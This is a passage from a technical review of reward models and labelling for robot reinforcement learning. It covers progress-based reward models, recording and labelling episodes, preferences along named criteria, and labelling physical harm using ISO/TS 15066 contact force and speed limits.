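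Under these labels, the lifting loop pays 0.375 on the way up and −0.6 on the way down, so each cycle loses 0.225. This prevents the policy from profiting by repetition, but it isn't the reward that Ng and colleagues analysed, and the total depends on how finely the robot divides its work. Finishing a task in two equal steps pays 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, while finishing it in ten pays about 2.9. Before discounting, a slower route earns more. A builder can avoid this by converting each change back into a progress level,

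new level = old level + change × (1 − old level)

and rewarding the difference between levels. Zhai and colleagues used this conversion to evaluate VLAC, but in training they used the model's score itself as the reward.

The VLAC paper trained a policy with PPO on real robot arms, using an eight-billion-parameter VLAC model to compute the reward and a two-billion-parameter one as the policy. The policy was first trained on nearly 100 human demonstrations. It wrote its actions as text, such as the number of millimetres to move along each axis, so PPO could use the probability of each action. The success rate rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes. The final rates were 90% for sweeping rubbish off a desk, 80% for moving a bowl, 80% for unfolding a mat and 100% for scooping rice.

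Each of those rates comes from ten trials, so one trial changes it by ten percentage points. Zhai and colleagues also didn't train a version with only a success signal, so the experiment shows that a progress-change reward can train a real robot, but not how much the step-by-step scores contributed.

A reward model also has to recognise failure. Zhai and colleagues tested VLAC on this using value-order correlation, a score introduced by Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*. The score compares the order of a model's progress estimates with the order of the frames. It is 1 if the estimates rise throughout, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if they fall throughout. On a dataset of successes and failures that VLAC hadn't trained on, and with one example of the task as a guide, the correlation was clearly lower for failed episodes (0.41)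 than for successful ones (0.83), but the estimates still tended to rise in failed episodes. One likely cause is that VLAC learned about setbacks from successful videos played in reverse, which look different from failures such as dropping a cup.

### Scoring with an untrained model

General vision-language models have already learned from many pictures of objects like cups and drawers, so some researchers use them without any reward training. For example, in Generative Value Learning (GVL), Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro 30 frames from an episode and asked it what percentage of the task was complete in each.

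When the frames were in order, the model tended to output steadily rising numbers whatever the robot had done. Ma and colleagues shuffled them so that the model had to judge each frame by its content. They kept the first frame as a fixed starting point because a reversed video often looks just as plausible as the original. GVL needs the whole episode before it can score any frame, so it suits sorting recordings better than guiding a robot during an attempt.

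GVL works poorly with open models. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) suspected that these models understand the video but are bad at writing numbers. Instead of asking for a number, they gave the model the video so far and asked whether it was true that the video showed a robot completing the task. The reward is the log probability the model assigns to the token "True". Each score takes one pass through the model and can be computed while the episode is still running.

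Chen and colleagues compared the two methods by value-order correlation on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot datasets, and on their own benchmark. They also included Robometer, a model trained on progress labels and episode comparisons.

| Method and model | Open X-Embodiment | ManiRewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GVL with Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.87 | 0.94 |
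| GVL with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | not tested |
| TOPReward with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | not tested |
| Robometer | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The result reverses on Gemini. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because Google's interface forces every prompt into a chat format, which also hurt TOPReward on open models. Builders therefore need to test the exact prompt and model together.

A score that simply rose with elapsed time would be perfect on this measure. Chen and colleagues checked for that by pairing successful videos with the wrong instructions. The average log-probability fell from −1.68 to −5.04 (equivalent to a probability of about 19% falling to under 1%), so the score depends on the task. Given a random success and a random failure, a related score ranked the success higher 94% of the time, compared with 93% for Robometer.

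To draw progress curves for this evaluation, Chen and colleagues rescaled each episode's scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. This would cause trouble in training, because it requires the finished episode and gives even a complete failure a score of 1 at some point. An online reward has to use the raw log-probability.

### Large Reward Models, and a direct comparison

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three separate models, each starting from Qwen3-VL-8B. The progress model outputs a level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the completion model outputs yes or no, and the contrastive model identifies which of two frames is closer to the goal. As with VLAC, the labels came from the order of frames in videos, here from 24 sources.

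The progress model matched the exact label only 13.9% of the time and came within 0.2 of it 50.6% of the time. Random guesses among the eleven levels would do so about 9% and 40% of the time. Some of the error may come from the labels, since a robot halfway through a video isn't always halfway through the task.

Wu and colleagues then used each model's scores as the reward for improving π0.5 with PPO in the ManiSkill3 simulator. They queried the reward model every ten steps and repeated its score in between.

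| Reward | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 55.6% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |
| Progress model | 58.9% |
| Completion model | 57.0% |
| Contrastive model | 56.6% |
| All three added together | 55.3% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| RoboReward | 53.4% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |

Adding the three outputs together did worse than using any one of them, perhaps because they aren't on a common scale. TOPReward had beaten Robometer at ordering frames, but it left the policy worse than at the start. A model can order the frames of good demonstrations very well and still be a poor reward for a policy that makes mistakes.

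However, the differences are small. Wu and colleagues trained one policy per reward, and each policy's success rate typically varied by one to three points between rounds of testing. Even training on the simulator's own reward raised the success rate by only five points, which made the reward models hard to distinguish.

They also rewarded the progress level rather than the difference between levels. A policy that hovers at 0.9 progress therefore receives a reward of 0.9 at every step, and if episodes end on success, it can earn more by never finishing. Success rates still rose, but the guarantee for rewarding differences doesn't cover this reward.

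Speed also affects the choice. The progress and completion models took about 0.35 seconds per query. The contrastive model took about seven seconds because it wrote a short explanation first, so it is practical only for recordings or in a simulator that can pause.

The stronger evidence comes from real robots. Wu and colleagues recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks and used the progress model to sort the recordings. They copied the best ones several times, cut the middling ones off shortly after their highest score, and threw out the worst. They then trained the policy to imitate the resulting set. Each figure below comes from 60 trials.

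| Task | Before | Sorted by untrained Qwen3-VL | Sorted by the progress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Can onto cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull out tissue | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The trained model improved performance on every task, while the untrained one worsened performance on two. Wu and colleagues didn't test a version in which a person kept only the successful attempts, so it isn't clear how much the progress scores add to an ordinary success label.

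### Different bodies, hidden state and long tasks

A reward model that ignores actions should in principle work on any robot. VLAC's value-order correlations, with and without one example of the task, show how far this holds:

| Dataset | In VLAC's training data | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 | Yes | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| DROID | Yes | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| RT-1 | No | 0.71 | 0.91 |
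| Dobb-E (camera on the gripper only) | No | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| RH20T | No | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| EgoDex (human hands) | No | 0.05 | 0.44 |

On a new embodiment, the estimates can be close to useless without an example demonstration. One demonstration recovers much of the lost performance, so a group with a new robot should expect to record at least one for each task. Training on more human video isn't a dependable substitute. When neither model was given a demonstration, a version of VLAC trained without the main human dataset reached 0.87 on RT-1, better than the full model.

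Hidden state is a harder problem because training can't recover information that isn't in the input. An image may not show whether a lid is tight or whether the gripper has a secure hold, and the arm often blocks the camera's view of the object during contact. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model which always returns a confident score can be unsafe even if its average error is low. They recommend testing whether models can decline to answer. If a model declines to score a step, the training loop would need a rule for handling it, such as asking a person or giving no reward.

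Long tasks combine these difficulties. When a robot has to put six cups in a cupboard, picking up the second looks almost the same as picking up the fifth, so a model can't infer how much work remains from two images or a few seconds of video. Labels based on time add another error, because they count waiting as progress and spread sudden progress over many frames. Zhang and colleagues propose giving the model an explicit memory of which subgoals the robot has completed, which are still to come and which it has undone. For the cups, that memory would have to record when one falls back out of the cupboard while the camera is following the next.

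## Recording episodes and labelling success, progress and quality

The general-purpose reward models in the previous section learned progress mostly from the order of frames, without anyone judging the episodes. To teach a reward model what people want, a builder needs recordings that people can judge and a way to collect their judgements. The builder has to get the recording right first, because old episodes can be labelled at any time but a force reading that nobody saved can't be recovered.

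### What to record

Labellers can see everything a chat model produced in its answer, but a video of a robot leaves out a good deal, including any difference between the movement the policy commanded and the movement the arm made. If the policy commands a movement of 2 cm and the joint sensors measure 0.5 cm, the arm has probably hit something, even if the video looks normal. Joint torques and contact forces would help confirm the contact.

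These readings need a shared clock. A gripper moving at 50 cm per second travels 5 cm in a tenth of a second, so if the camera lags the joint readings by that long, a collision appears to follow the wrong movement. Fifty readings a second may be enough for the policy but not for the force sensor, because an impact lasting 5 milliseconds can fall between two readings 20 milliseconds apart.

The record should also include every moment when a person took control, and the versions of the policy and robot software. For a token policy, it should include the probability of each action. PPO compares the new policy's probabilities with those of the version that acted, and if these weren't saved, the trainer would have to reload the old weights to compute them.

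Two episode formats are widely used. RLDS, from Google, stores an episode as a list of steps, each with an observation, an action and a reward. LeRobot, from Hugging Face, stores numerical data in tables and camera images as compressed video. Both let users define extra fields, which are marked "optional" below.

| What to record | Why a label may depend on it | RLDS | LeRobot |
|---|---|---|---|
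| Camera video | Annotators judge mainly from it | Inside each step | Separate video files |
| Time of each reading | Matches a contact to the action that caused it | Optional | Standard |
| Instruction | Defines success | Optional, but common | Standard |
| Commanded action | Shows what the policy tried to do | Standard | Standard |
| Executed movement | Shows what the arm did | Usually in the observation | Usually in the robot state |
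| Joint torques and contact forces | Reveal pressure that a camera misses | Optional | Optional |
| Human interventions | Separate the person's actions from the policy's | Optional | Optional |
| Policy and software versions | Identify which policy produced the behaviour | Optional | Optional |

Many datasets lack the optional fields. For *Eval-Actions*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 13,000 episodes on real robot arms, averaging about 14 seconds each. They stored colour and depth video, joint and gripper positions, actions, the task description, a success label and whether a person or a policy was in control. Of the seven datasets they compared, including their own, only RH20T has force readings.

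A preference label applies to a pair of episodes, so neither format has an obvious place to store it. A separate table can hold the two episode numbers, the question, the answer and the annotator's identity.

### What each kind of label costs and teaches

| Label | Human time | Main ambiguity | What it can teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success button | A few seconds after each attempt | Conditions that the instruction leaves out | Which attempts reached the goal |
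| Progress score | Several judgements per episode | How to score a setback | Which parts of an attempt helped |
| Pairwise preference | Watching two attempts for one answer | Which respect matters most | Which of two successes is better |
| Intervention | Watching the robot live | How cautious the operator is | When an attempt began to go wrong, and a better action |

Zhang and colleagues describe reward sketching, in which a person draws a rough curve of progress over the episode, which takes less work than scoring every moment. Interventions are the hardest labels to collect afterwards, because an operator has to be at the controls during the episode. An episode without an intervention isn't necessarily good, since the operator may have reacted too late.

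Programs often misjudge whether a robot has succeeded at a task. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulator's success checks with human judgements of 6,500 kitchen episodes, and the two agreed on only 69% of them. Reinforcement learning on these checks would reward the mistakes they accept. One check accepted an episode that left a mug lying on its side under a coffee machine, because the mug was near the dispenser and the gripper had moved away. Another accepted an episode in which the robot turned a stove knob up when the instruction was to lower the heat, because the knob still ended within the "low" range.

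Experts can agree on quality if they share a rubric. Liu and colleagues had ten experts score episodes from 1 to 10 for task success, smoothness, visible collisions and speed. On average, each expert's scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the other experts' scores. However, the episodes included both successes and failures, and the researchers told the experts which were which. Part of the agreement therefore comes from everyone giving the failures low scores, and the experts could agree much less about how successful episodes compare with each other.

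Narrow questions about timing also give repeatable answers. For *RoboInF* (2026), one annotator marked moments of contact in 16 episodes, then marked them again at least a day later. The two sets of marks differed by 0.052 seconds on average, but this doesn't measure agreement between different annotators.

There is less evidence on preferences. For *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026), ten people compared successful robot clips on a scale from −100 to 100, where zero meant no preference. The reported win rates imply that they rated about 13% of pairs equal. Torne and colleagues collected preferences on four real-robot tasks but didn't report how often annotators agreed. Builders therefore can't assume that annotators will agree on robot clips at the 73% rate Ouyang and colleagues found for text.

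Annotators sometimes disagree because they want different things. One may want the table set quickly, while another wants it set quietly. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of what people want a robot to do in a given scene, treats differences between people as real preferences and checks quality by asking the same person again. *RoboFAC* (2025), a dataset of robot failures, gave 10% of its samples to two annotators. A labelling team can both repeat questions to the same person and give some samples to two people. If people often contradict their own earlier answers, the question or the video is unclear. If each person is consistent but they still disagree with each other, the team has to decide whose preference to follow.

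### Why two episodes are harder to compare than two paragraphs

Comparing two videos takes longer than comparing two paragraphs, which a rater can skim and reread. Speeding up the videos risks hiding a brief contact. Christiano and colleagues' raters could work quickly because their clips were short. A rater comparing two attempts at setting a table, each two minutes long, has four minutes of video to watch and gives one answer. If the policy acts five times a second, each attempt contains 600 actions, and the answer doesn't show which of them made one attempt better.

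The attempts may have started from different positions. If the toast lay further from the plate in one attempt, the robot would need more time even if it performed just as well. Liu and colleagues corrected for this by comparing completion times only within the same task and starting region.

When annotators compare two episodes, often neither is better in every respect. Torne and colleagues describe one robot that picks up toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, and another that uses a spatula but drops the toast. To choose the better episode overall, annotators must weigh hygiene against dropping the toast, and they may disagree. Cutting the videos into short clips saves viewing time, but the clips being compared may then come from different stages of the task.

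### Preferences in named respects

Freeform Preference Learning, the method Torne and colleagues developed, asks about one respect at a time. The annotator watches two complete episodes side by side and chooses the better one for speed, then for hygiene, and so on, or marks the two as equal. Training ignores the equal pairs. For the others, it uses the Bradley-Terry formula with the name of the respect, *l*, as an extra input:

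P(A preferred to B in respect l) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, l) − r(B, l))))

Suppose the reward model gives the episode with the gripper fingers 1.0 for speed and −0.5 for hygiene, and the episode with the spatula 0.2 for speed and 0.9 for hygiene. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first episode is about 69% for speed and 20% for hygiene. If the annotator chooses the first episode for speed and the second for hygiene, the two losses are 0.37 and 0.22, which add up to a loss of 0.59 for the pair. If the model gave each episode a single overall score, these two answers would push that score in opposite directions.

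The reward model is a vision-language model with four billion parameters. It receives frames from two cameras and a question that names the criterion to score. It outputs a score for each moment based on the frames so far, and these scores add up to the episode's score. Because the criterion is named in ordinary text, labels for "fast" can also improve the scores for "speed".

Torne and colleagues wrote the scores into the policy's instruction and trained π0.5 to imitate every episode, good or bad. Many methods would instead add the scores together and run reinforcement learning on the total. An instruction might be to put the toast on the plate with speed 0.5 and hygiene −2.1, where each number is in standard deviations from the average. The policy learns how behaviour varies with each score, and the user asks for high scores when the robot runs. Imitation doesn't need action probabilities,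 so the method works with a flow-matching policy.

They tested the method with one robot arm on four real tasks:

| Task | Demonstrations | Policy episodes | Pairs compared | Respects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 100 | 270 | 325 | 5 |
| Put toast on a plate | 148 | 128 | 295 | 5 |
| Fold shorts | 138 | 130 | 239 | 10 |
| Put a cube in a chosen bowl | 0 | 400 | 250 | 3 |

One baseline imitated the demonstrations, and another also imitated the policy's successful attempts. A third used overall preferences but trained the policy the same way as the new method and, for most tasks, had about as many labels. Each method had 20 attempts per task.

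| Task | Demonstrations only | With added successes | Overall preferences | Named preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 68% | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Put toast on a plate | 15% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 10% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in a chosen bowl | 33% | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 31% | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The reported gain of 38 percentage points is the difference between 75% and 37%, so it covers only the real tasks. The cube task favours the new method because the user can ask for a high score for a particular bowl, while the baselines place the cube almost at random. Without that task, the gain over the same baseline is still about 33 points. The comparison with overall preferences is the most informative because the policies were trained the same way and only the labels differed.

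The result was less clear in simulation, on a task that required placing two objects in the right order without dropping them. Named preferences reached 84% success and overall preferences 79%, a gap within the margin of error. Methods that learned from success labels reached only 9% to 17%. How the policy used the scores also mattered a lot. Averaging the named scores into one number and using it to weight the training examples gave only 18% success.

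In a second simulated task, the robot had to put a nut on one of two pegs. The demonstrations for the left peg included fast ones, but those for the right peg were all slow. When asked for both speed and the right peg, a combination absent from the demonstrations, the policy took about 253 steps, while the policies trained on overall preferences took more than 390.

Named preferences were about 1.85 times faster to collect per label because one viewing produces several labels. A pair that yields five labels still takes about 2.7 times as long as a pair that yields one.

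Annotators chose the respects themselves only for the toast task, where they wrote 41 different names that the researchers sorted into six groups. For the other three tasks the researchers fixed the list in advance, so most of the real-robot evidence concerns preferences on listed respects rather than on ones annotators chose freely. The trained policy also accepts only a fixed list of respects, and someone has to choose the target scores. "Damage" was one of the respects, but physical harm needs its own labels.

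### Robometer and labels without annotators

Collecting a few hundred comparisons per task is practical for four tasks but not for thousands. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for unfamiliar tasks and robots by generating comparisons from existing recordings.

The RBM-1M dataset has 1,059,370 entries from 21 robot embodiments, along with videos of people. An entry is a video paired with an instruction, so one recording can count several times. For example, its developers turned 34,098 recordings of AgiBot robots into 216,911 entries by including the instruction for each smaller step. They kept at most 32 frames per entry, or about one every 0.4 seconds for a 14-second episode. That is enough to judge progress, but a brief collision could fall between frames.

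Robometer is a vision-language model with four billion parameters. During training it receives an instruction and two videos, with eight frames from each. It outputs progress and success for each frame of the first video, and a choice of which video better completes the task. Training adds three losses:

total loss = progress loss + success loss + preference loss

For a successful episode, the progress target is the share of the video that has passed, so the fourth of eight frames has a target of 0.5. The model assigns a probability to each of ten progress bins, and the score is the probability-weighted average of the bins. For failed episodes, the team usually omitted the progress loss because nobody had recorded how far the robot got. The success target is 0 until the task is complete and 1 afterwards. The preference loss is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to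 the better video.

A robot in training produces one video at a time, so the reward comes from the progress output. The preference loss still improves the progress output because all the outputs share one network. With a Bradley-Terry loss, the model would instead score each video separately. When Liang and colleagues tried this, the model was much worse at ranking episodes.

They made the preference labels in three ways, without asking anyone to compare videos:

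- **Failures paired with successes.** Given a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, the label favours the success.
- **Swapped instructions.** Given attempts at two different tasks and the instruction for one of them, the label favours the attempt that matches. The other attempt gets a progress target of zero.
- **Rewound video.** The software plays part of a successful episode forwards and then backwards, with progress targets that fall as the video reverses. The label favours the ordinary forward version.

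Operators often leave the camera running after a task is finished, so the team still had to watch ten episodes from each data source and mark where the task ended, which took about two minutes per source. Where the endings varied too much, they used the episodes only for comparisons.

Robometer was tested on new recordings from three institutions. The table gives its ranking correlation, which is 1 if it ranks all failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order and about 0 for guessing. The table also gives the average gap between the final scores of successes and failures, on a scale from 0 to 1.

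| Training | Ranking correlation | Gap in final score |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With preference labels, but no recorded failures | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Full Robometer, with recorded failures | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Full version without rewound video | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Full version without swapped instructions | 0.56 | 0.26 |

Comparisons therefore helped even before the model had trained on any real failures, and rewinding helped more than swapping instructions. The full model chose the better of two attempts at the same task 82.5% of the time. A gap of 0.32 still means failures received substantial scores.

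Liang and colleagues then used Robometer to improve π0 on a real arm. They used reinforcement learning to train a small extra policy that selects the random noise from which π0 generates its movements. Robometer's output also determined when each attempt ended, and people only had to reset the scene. They compared Robometer with RoboReward, a rival model whose training set includes successful videos relabelled with other instructions.

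| Real task | Before training | With RoboReward | With Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a bowl from a dish rack to the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Put corn in a pot, then put the lid on | 20% | 20% | 70% |

The bowl task took less than 45 minutes of training. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The results are strong evidence that Robometer can work, but 20 trials on each of two tasks are too few to show reliably how often it will. In Wu and colleagues' simulated comparison, Robometer raised the success rate by less than two percentage points.

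A group that has recorded its own failures can improve Robometer further by fine-tuning it on them. Fine-tuning on about 11,000 successes and failures from *RoboFAC* raised Robometer's ranking correlation on that dataset from 0.44 to 0.80. The underlying vision-language model, fine-tuned on the same data without Robometer's training, reached only 0.10.

### What made-up failures leave out

Like the reversed videos that VLAC was trained on, rewound videos don't look like real accidents. They contain only scenes that occurred during a success, so they can't show, for example, a dropped cup on the floor.

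Swapping an episode's instruction for another creates a different kind of failure, in which the robot competently does the wrong task. Robometer recognised these failures 97.6% of the time, but it was much less accurate on better and worse attempts at the same task. Accuracy on swapped instructions therefore gives little indication of how well a model will detect that a towel is folded almost, but not quite, correctly.

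Liang and colleagues also created failed attempts in the LIBERO simulator by adding random noise to successful actions. Such noise tends to produce unsteady movements and near misses, whereas a trained policy may reach steadily for the wrong place every time. The researchers acknowledge that Robometer may miss rare failures and, like other video-based models, force or grip problems that aren't yet visible.

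None of the three labelling methods compares two complete successes that differ in care or cleanliness, so they can't replace the preferences that Torne and colleagues collected.

Recorded failures would fill some of these gaps, but published datasets contain few. Liu and colleagues' comparison lists no failures for five of the six earlier datasets. The sixth, RoboMIND, has about 1,600 in 107,000 episodes, and most of those are cases where the robot had to grasp an object again. *Eval-Actions* has 2,800 failures, about a fifth of its episodes. In RBM-1M, sources that include both failures and successes supply about 13% of the entries, and nearly three-quarters of those entries come from simulators.

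Robots fail often enough to supply the data. A policy with a 20% success rate produces 80 failures in every 100 attempts, but demonstration datasets are meant for imitation, so their makers have little reason to keep bad examples. RoboArena, one of the sources for RBM-1M, instead collects episodes from tests of robot policies. Most of these attempts failed, and the people running the tests scored how far each one got. A group that already tests its policies could save the same data with little extra work.

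### Vision-language models as annotators

Labelling recorded robot attempts by hand would be slow, so some researchers use a vision-language model instead. In RL-VLM-F (2024), this model compares two images and chooses the one closer to the goal. Researchers then train an ordinary reward model on those choices, much as they would on human preferences in RLHF (Zhang et al.).

The quality of the labels depends heavily on the annotating model and its input. Liang and colleagues tested the RL-VLM-F procedure with GPT-5 mini, giving it only the last frame of each episode. The model chose the better of two attempts at the same task 55.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and 65.1% of the time when the attempts were at different tasks. This version would have produced labels that were mostly noise, though a larger model given the whole video might do better.

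Judging success is easier to automate. Lyu and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, matched human judgments on 86% of simulated episodes when given the instruction and the final images. Without an image of the starting scene, a model can wrongly require extra steps, such as closing a cabinet door that was open before the robot began.

The PROVE system has a vision-language model write down the conditions for success before it receives images of the outcome. The model drafts the conditions from the instruction, corrects them using images of the starting scene and the object, and refines them with a generated picture of the finished task. It then checks the conditions against 18 real images from the end of the episode, without using the generated picture. With this method, an eight-billion-parameter model's labels matched people's 96.8% of the time, up from 82.5% when it used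 only the instruction and final images. Where PROVE and the simulator's own checks disagreed, people who reviewed the episodes blind agreed with PROVE about 95% of the time. All the episodes were simulated, though, and covered short actions such as closing a door or turning a knob.

PROVE is too slow to score thousands of attempts during training, so Lyu and colleagues trained a smaller model on its labels. The smaller model is about 38 times faster, and its judgements match people's 91.2% of the time. It also identifies which condition failed and how badly, so the policy loses less reward for leaving a door slightly open than for leaving it wide open. In PPO training, this graded reward produced a success rate two points higher than a plain pass or fail from the same model, and 4.6 points higher than the simulator's own reward. Both versions score only the end of the episode, so neither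 would penalise a collision along the way.

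## Labelling physical harm

Builders who want a reward model to learn about physical harm need labels that record the harm itself. A preference label records only which of two episodes the annotator preferred, even when the reason was that the robot hurt somebody in the other. The reward model would have to learn from a few such comparisons that injury matters, what counts as an injury and how bad each one was.

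Methods for labelling harmful text are a poor guide to labelling physical harm. A labeller can usually judge a chat answer by reading it, because most of the relevant context is in the conversation. The same robot movement can be safe or dangerous depending on whether somebody is in the way and what the gripper is holding. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts handing a baby a toy with handing a baby a knife, which can take exactly the same movement. The danger can also depend on what happens next, since a phone on a cold cooktop is safe until somebody turns on the heat. The labeller therefore needs to see who is nearby, what the robot is holding and enough video after the movement to judge its consequences.

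### Separate fields for each part of the harm

A single harm score from 1 to 10 would combine harms that training may need to treat differently, such as a broken plate and a bruised hand. A label with separate fields is more useful. The table shows these fields for two invented events.

| Field | Possible values | Robot knocks hot tea onto a person's hand | Person reaches in, and the robot's knife stops 2 cm from their hand |
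|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what was harmed | Adult, child, animal, property, robot, nobody | Adult | Nobody |
| Mechanism | Impact, crushing, cutting, heat, spill, fall | Spill, then heat | Cutting |
| Severity | None, minor, moderate or severe, both actual and possible | Actual: minor. Possible: severe | Actual: none. Possible: severe |
| Reversibility | Full, partial, none | Full | Nothing to reverse |
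| Cause | Policy, instruction, person, hardware, unclear | Policy | Person |
| Near miss | Yes or no, with the margin | No | Yes, by 2 cm |
| Annotator confidence | Low, medium or high for each field | High for mechanism, low for severity | High for all |

The mechanism field separates impact from crushing because a hand that can move away from a robot tolerates more force than a hand trapped against a table. Clamping and squeezing are also the most common injuries from industrial robots, according to *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*. The field has to accept an ordered list of values, since a spill may do no damage until the liquid burns someone.

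A more severe harm can be easier to reverse than a less severe one. A scraped knuckle hurts but heals within days, while a robot that throws a wedding ring into the rubbish injures nobody but may cause a permanent loss.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) used the same four severity levels as the table. Raters judged the most likely injury in a scene, then judged it again after an action the robot might take. In one scene, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell the grandmother. The danger existed before the robot acted, so a label that recorded only "risk of poisoning" would count against a robot that was helping.

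The cause field prevents a similar mistake. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ask how a robot that is standing still can remain "safe" if a person runs into it. If the label lists the policy as the cause of that collision, training will discourage standing still, even though it was the right thing to do.

To capture near misses, a safety label needs to show how close an episode came to breaking a rule, as well as whether it did. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which scores the safety of recorded simulator episodes, reports both for every rule. One rule caps joint torque at 87 newton-metres, so an episode that peaks at 85 passes with a margin of 2. The thresholds must come from a safety standard, a hardware limit or another outside reference, not from the typical behaviour of the policies under test, since clumsy policies would then result in looser thresholds.

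Annotators also need a way to record that they can't tell whether a contact hurt somebody. The video may clearly show the arm touching a person, but it doesn't show force. If the form only offers "harm" and "no harm", annotators will label many of these cases "no harm", and the reward model will learn that they were safe.

Another field worth adding is the last moment at which somebody could have prevented the injury, which Jindal and colleagues asked raters to identify. In a 30-second episode, this timestamp can help distinguish the movement that made a collision unavoidable from the collision itself, which may come a second or two later.

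### Contact limits from industrial robotics

Engineers already have numerical limits for one kind of harm, a robot bumping into or squeezing a person. In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that limits force and pressure on 29 regions of the body. Zanella and colleagues report that ISO copied these limits unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for integrating industrial robots into workplaces. The 2025 revision also stopped treating robots themselves as "collaborative" and now uses the term only for particular applications, because an arm that is safe while carrying a sponge may not be safe while carrying a screwdriver.

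The force limits in ISO/TS 15066 are based on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes the other main source, recommendations from the German accident insurers' research institute. People tolerate more force if it is brief, so the standard allows at least twice as much in contacts shorter than half a second. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) gives the limit for the back of the hand as 280 newtons (N) during the first half-second and 140 N after that.

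To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the robot and the hand as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring stands for the flesh. When the robot hits the hand, the spring compresses until both are moving at the same speed, and the force peaks at that moment. The energy that goes into the spring is ½μv². Here v is the robot's speed relative to the hand, and μ is the reduced mass, which combines the mass of the hand, m_H, with that of the robot, m_R:

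μ = (m_H × m_R) / (m_H + m_R)

A spring of stiffness k under a force F holds an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's constants. A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m. The specification counts half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the whole load, so an arm with 8 kg of moving parts holding a 1 kg object counts as 5 kg. The reduced mass is then 0.6 × 5 / 5.6, or 0.536 kg, and √(0.536 × 75,000) is about 200. Dividing the 280 N force limit by 200 gives a permitted speed of 1.4 m/s.

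That speed assumes that the hand can move away. For a hand that can't, Svarny and colleagues treat its mass as infinite, so μ becomes the robot's full 5 kg. ISO/TS 15066 itself accounts for trapping only by lowering the force limit, but Zanella and colleagues also recommend the infinite-mass version for a trapped body part. The same 5 kg robot therefore has very different speed limits depending on what it might hit:

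| What the robot hits | Force limit | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand that is free to move, first half-second | 280 N | 1.40 m/s |
| Hand trapped against a table, first half-second | 280 N | 0.46 m/s |
| Hand trapped against a table, after half a second | 140 N | 0.23 m/s |
| Face (4.4 kg, 75 N per millimetre) | 65 N | 0.16 m/s |

The formula is just as useful for labelling, where it estimates peak force from recorded speed. If the joint readings show that the gripper hit a free hand at 0.5 m/s, the estimated peak force is 0.5 × 200, or 100 N, well under the limit. At 2 m/s it is about 400 N, well over. Software can therefore label many recorded contacts without a force sensor, as long as somebody has marked what the robot hit.

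These estimates are rough. Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions between three robot arms and an instrument that imitates a hand. In some set-ups, the arm could move at up to four times the speed the formula allows and still stay within the force limits. A soft cover on the robot cut the force of brief impacts by about 40%. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification's rule underestimates the robot's mass in some arm positions, so the estimated force can also be too low. A measured force should replace the estimate whenever one is available.

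The limits also mark the start of pain, not of injury. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports that volunteers began to feel pain below the ISO/TS 15066 limits, while the most they could bear was above them. Even at that level, very few had any bruising. The limits can therefore help separate "none" from "minor" in the severity field, but not "moderate" from "severe".

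A builder can't use the speed formula to decide whether a movement with a sharp object, such as a knife, was safe. The permitted force is the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area, so halving the area halves the permitted speed. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* notes that ISO/TS 15066 doesn't allow sharp shapes on a collaborative robot's surface at all, and counts a contact area of 0.5 cm² as sharp. A knife edge has a far smaller contact area than that.

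### Whom the limits leave out

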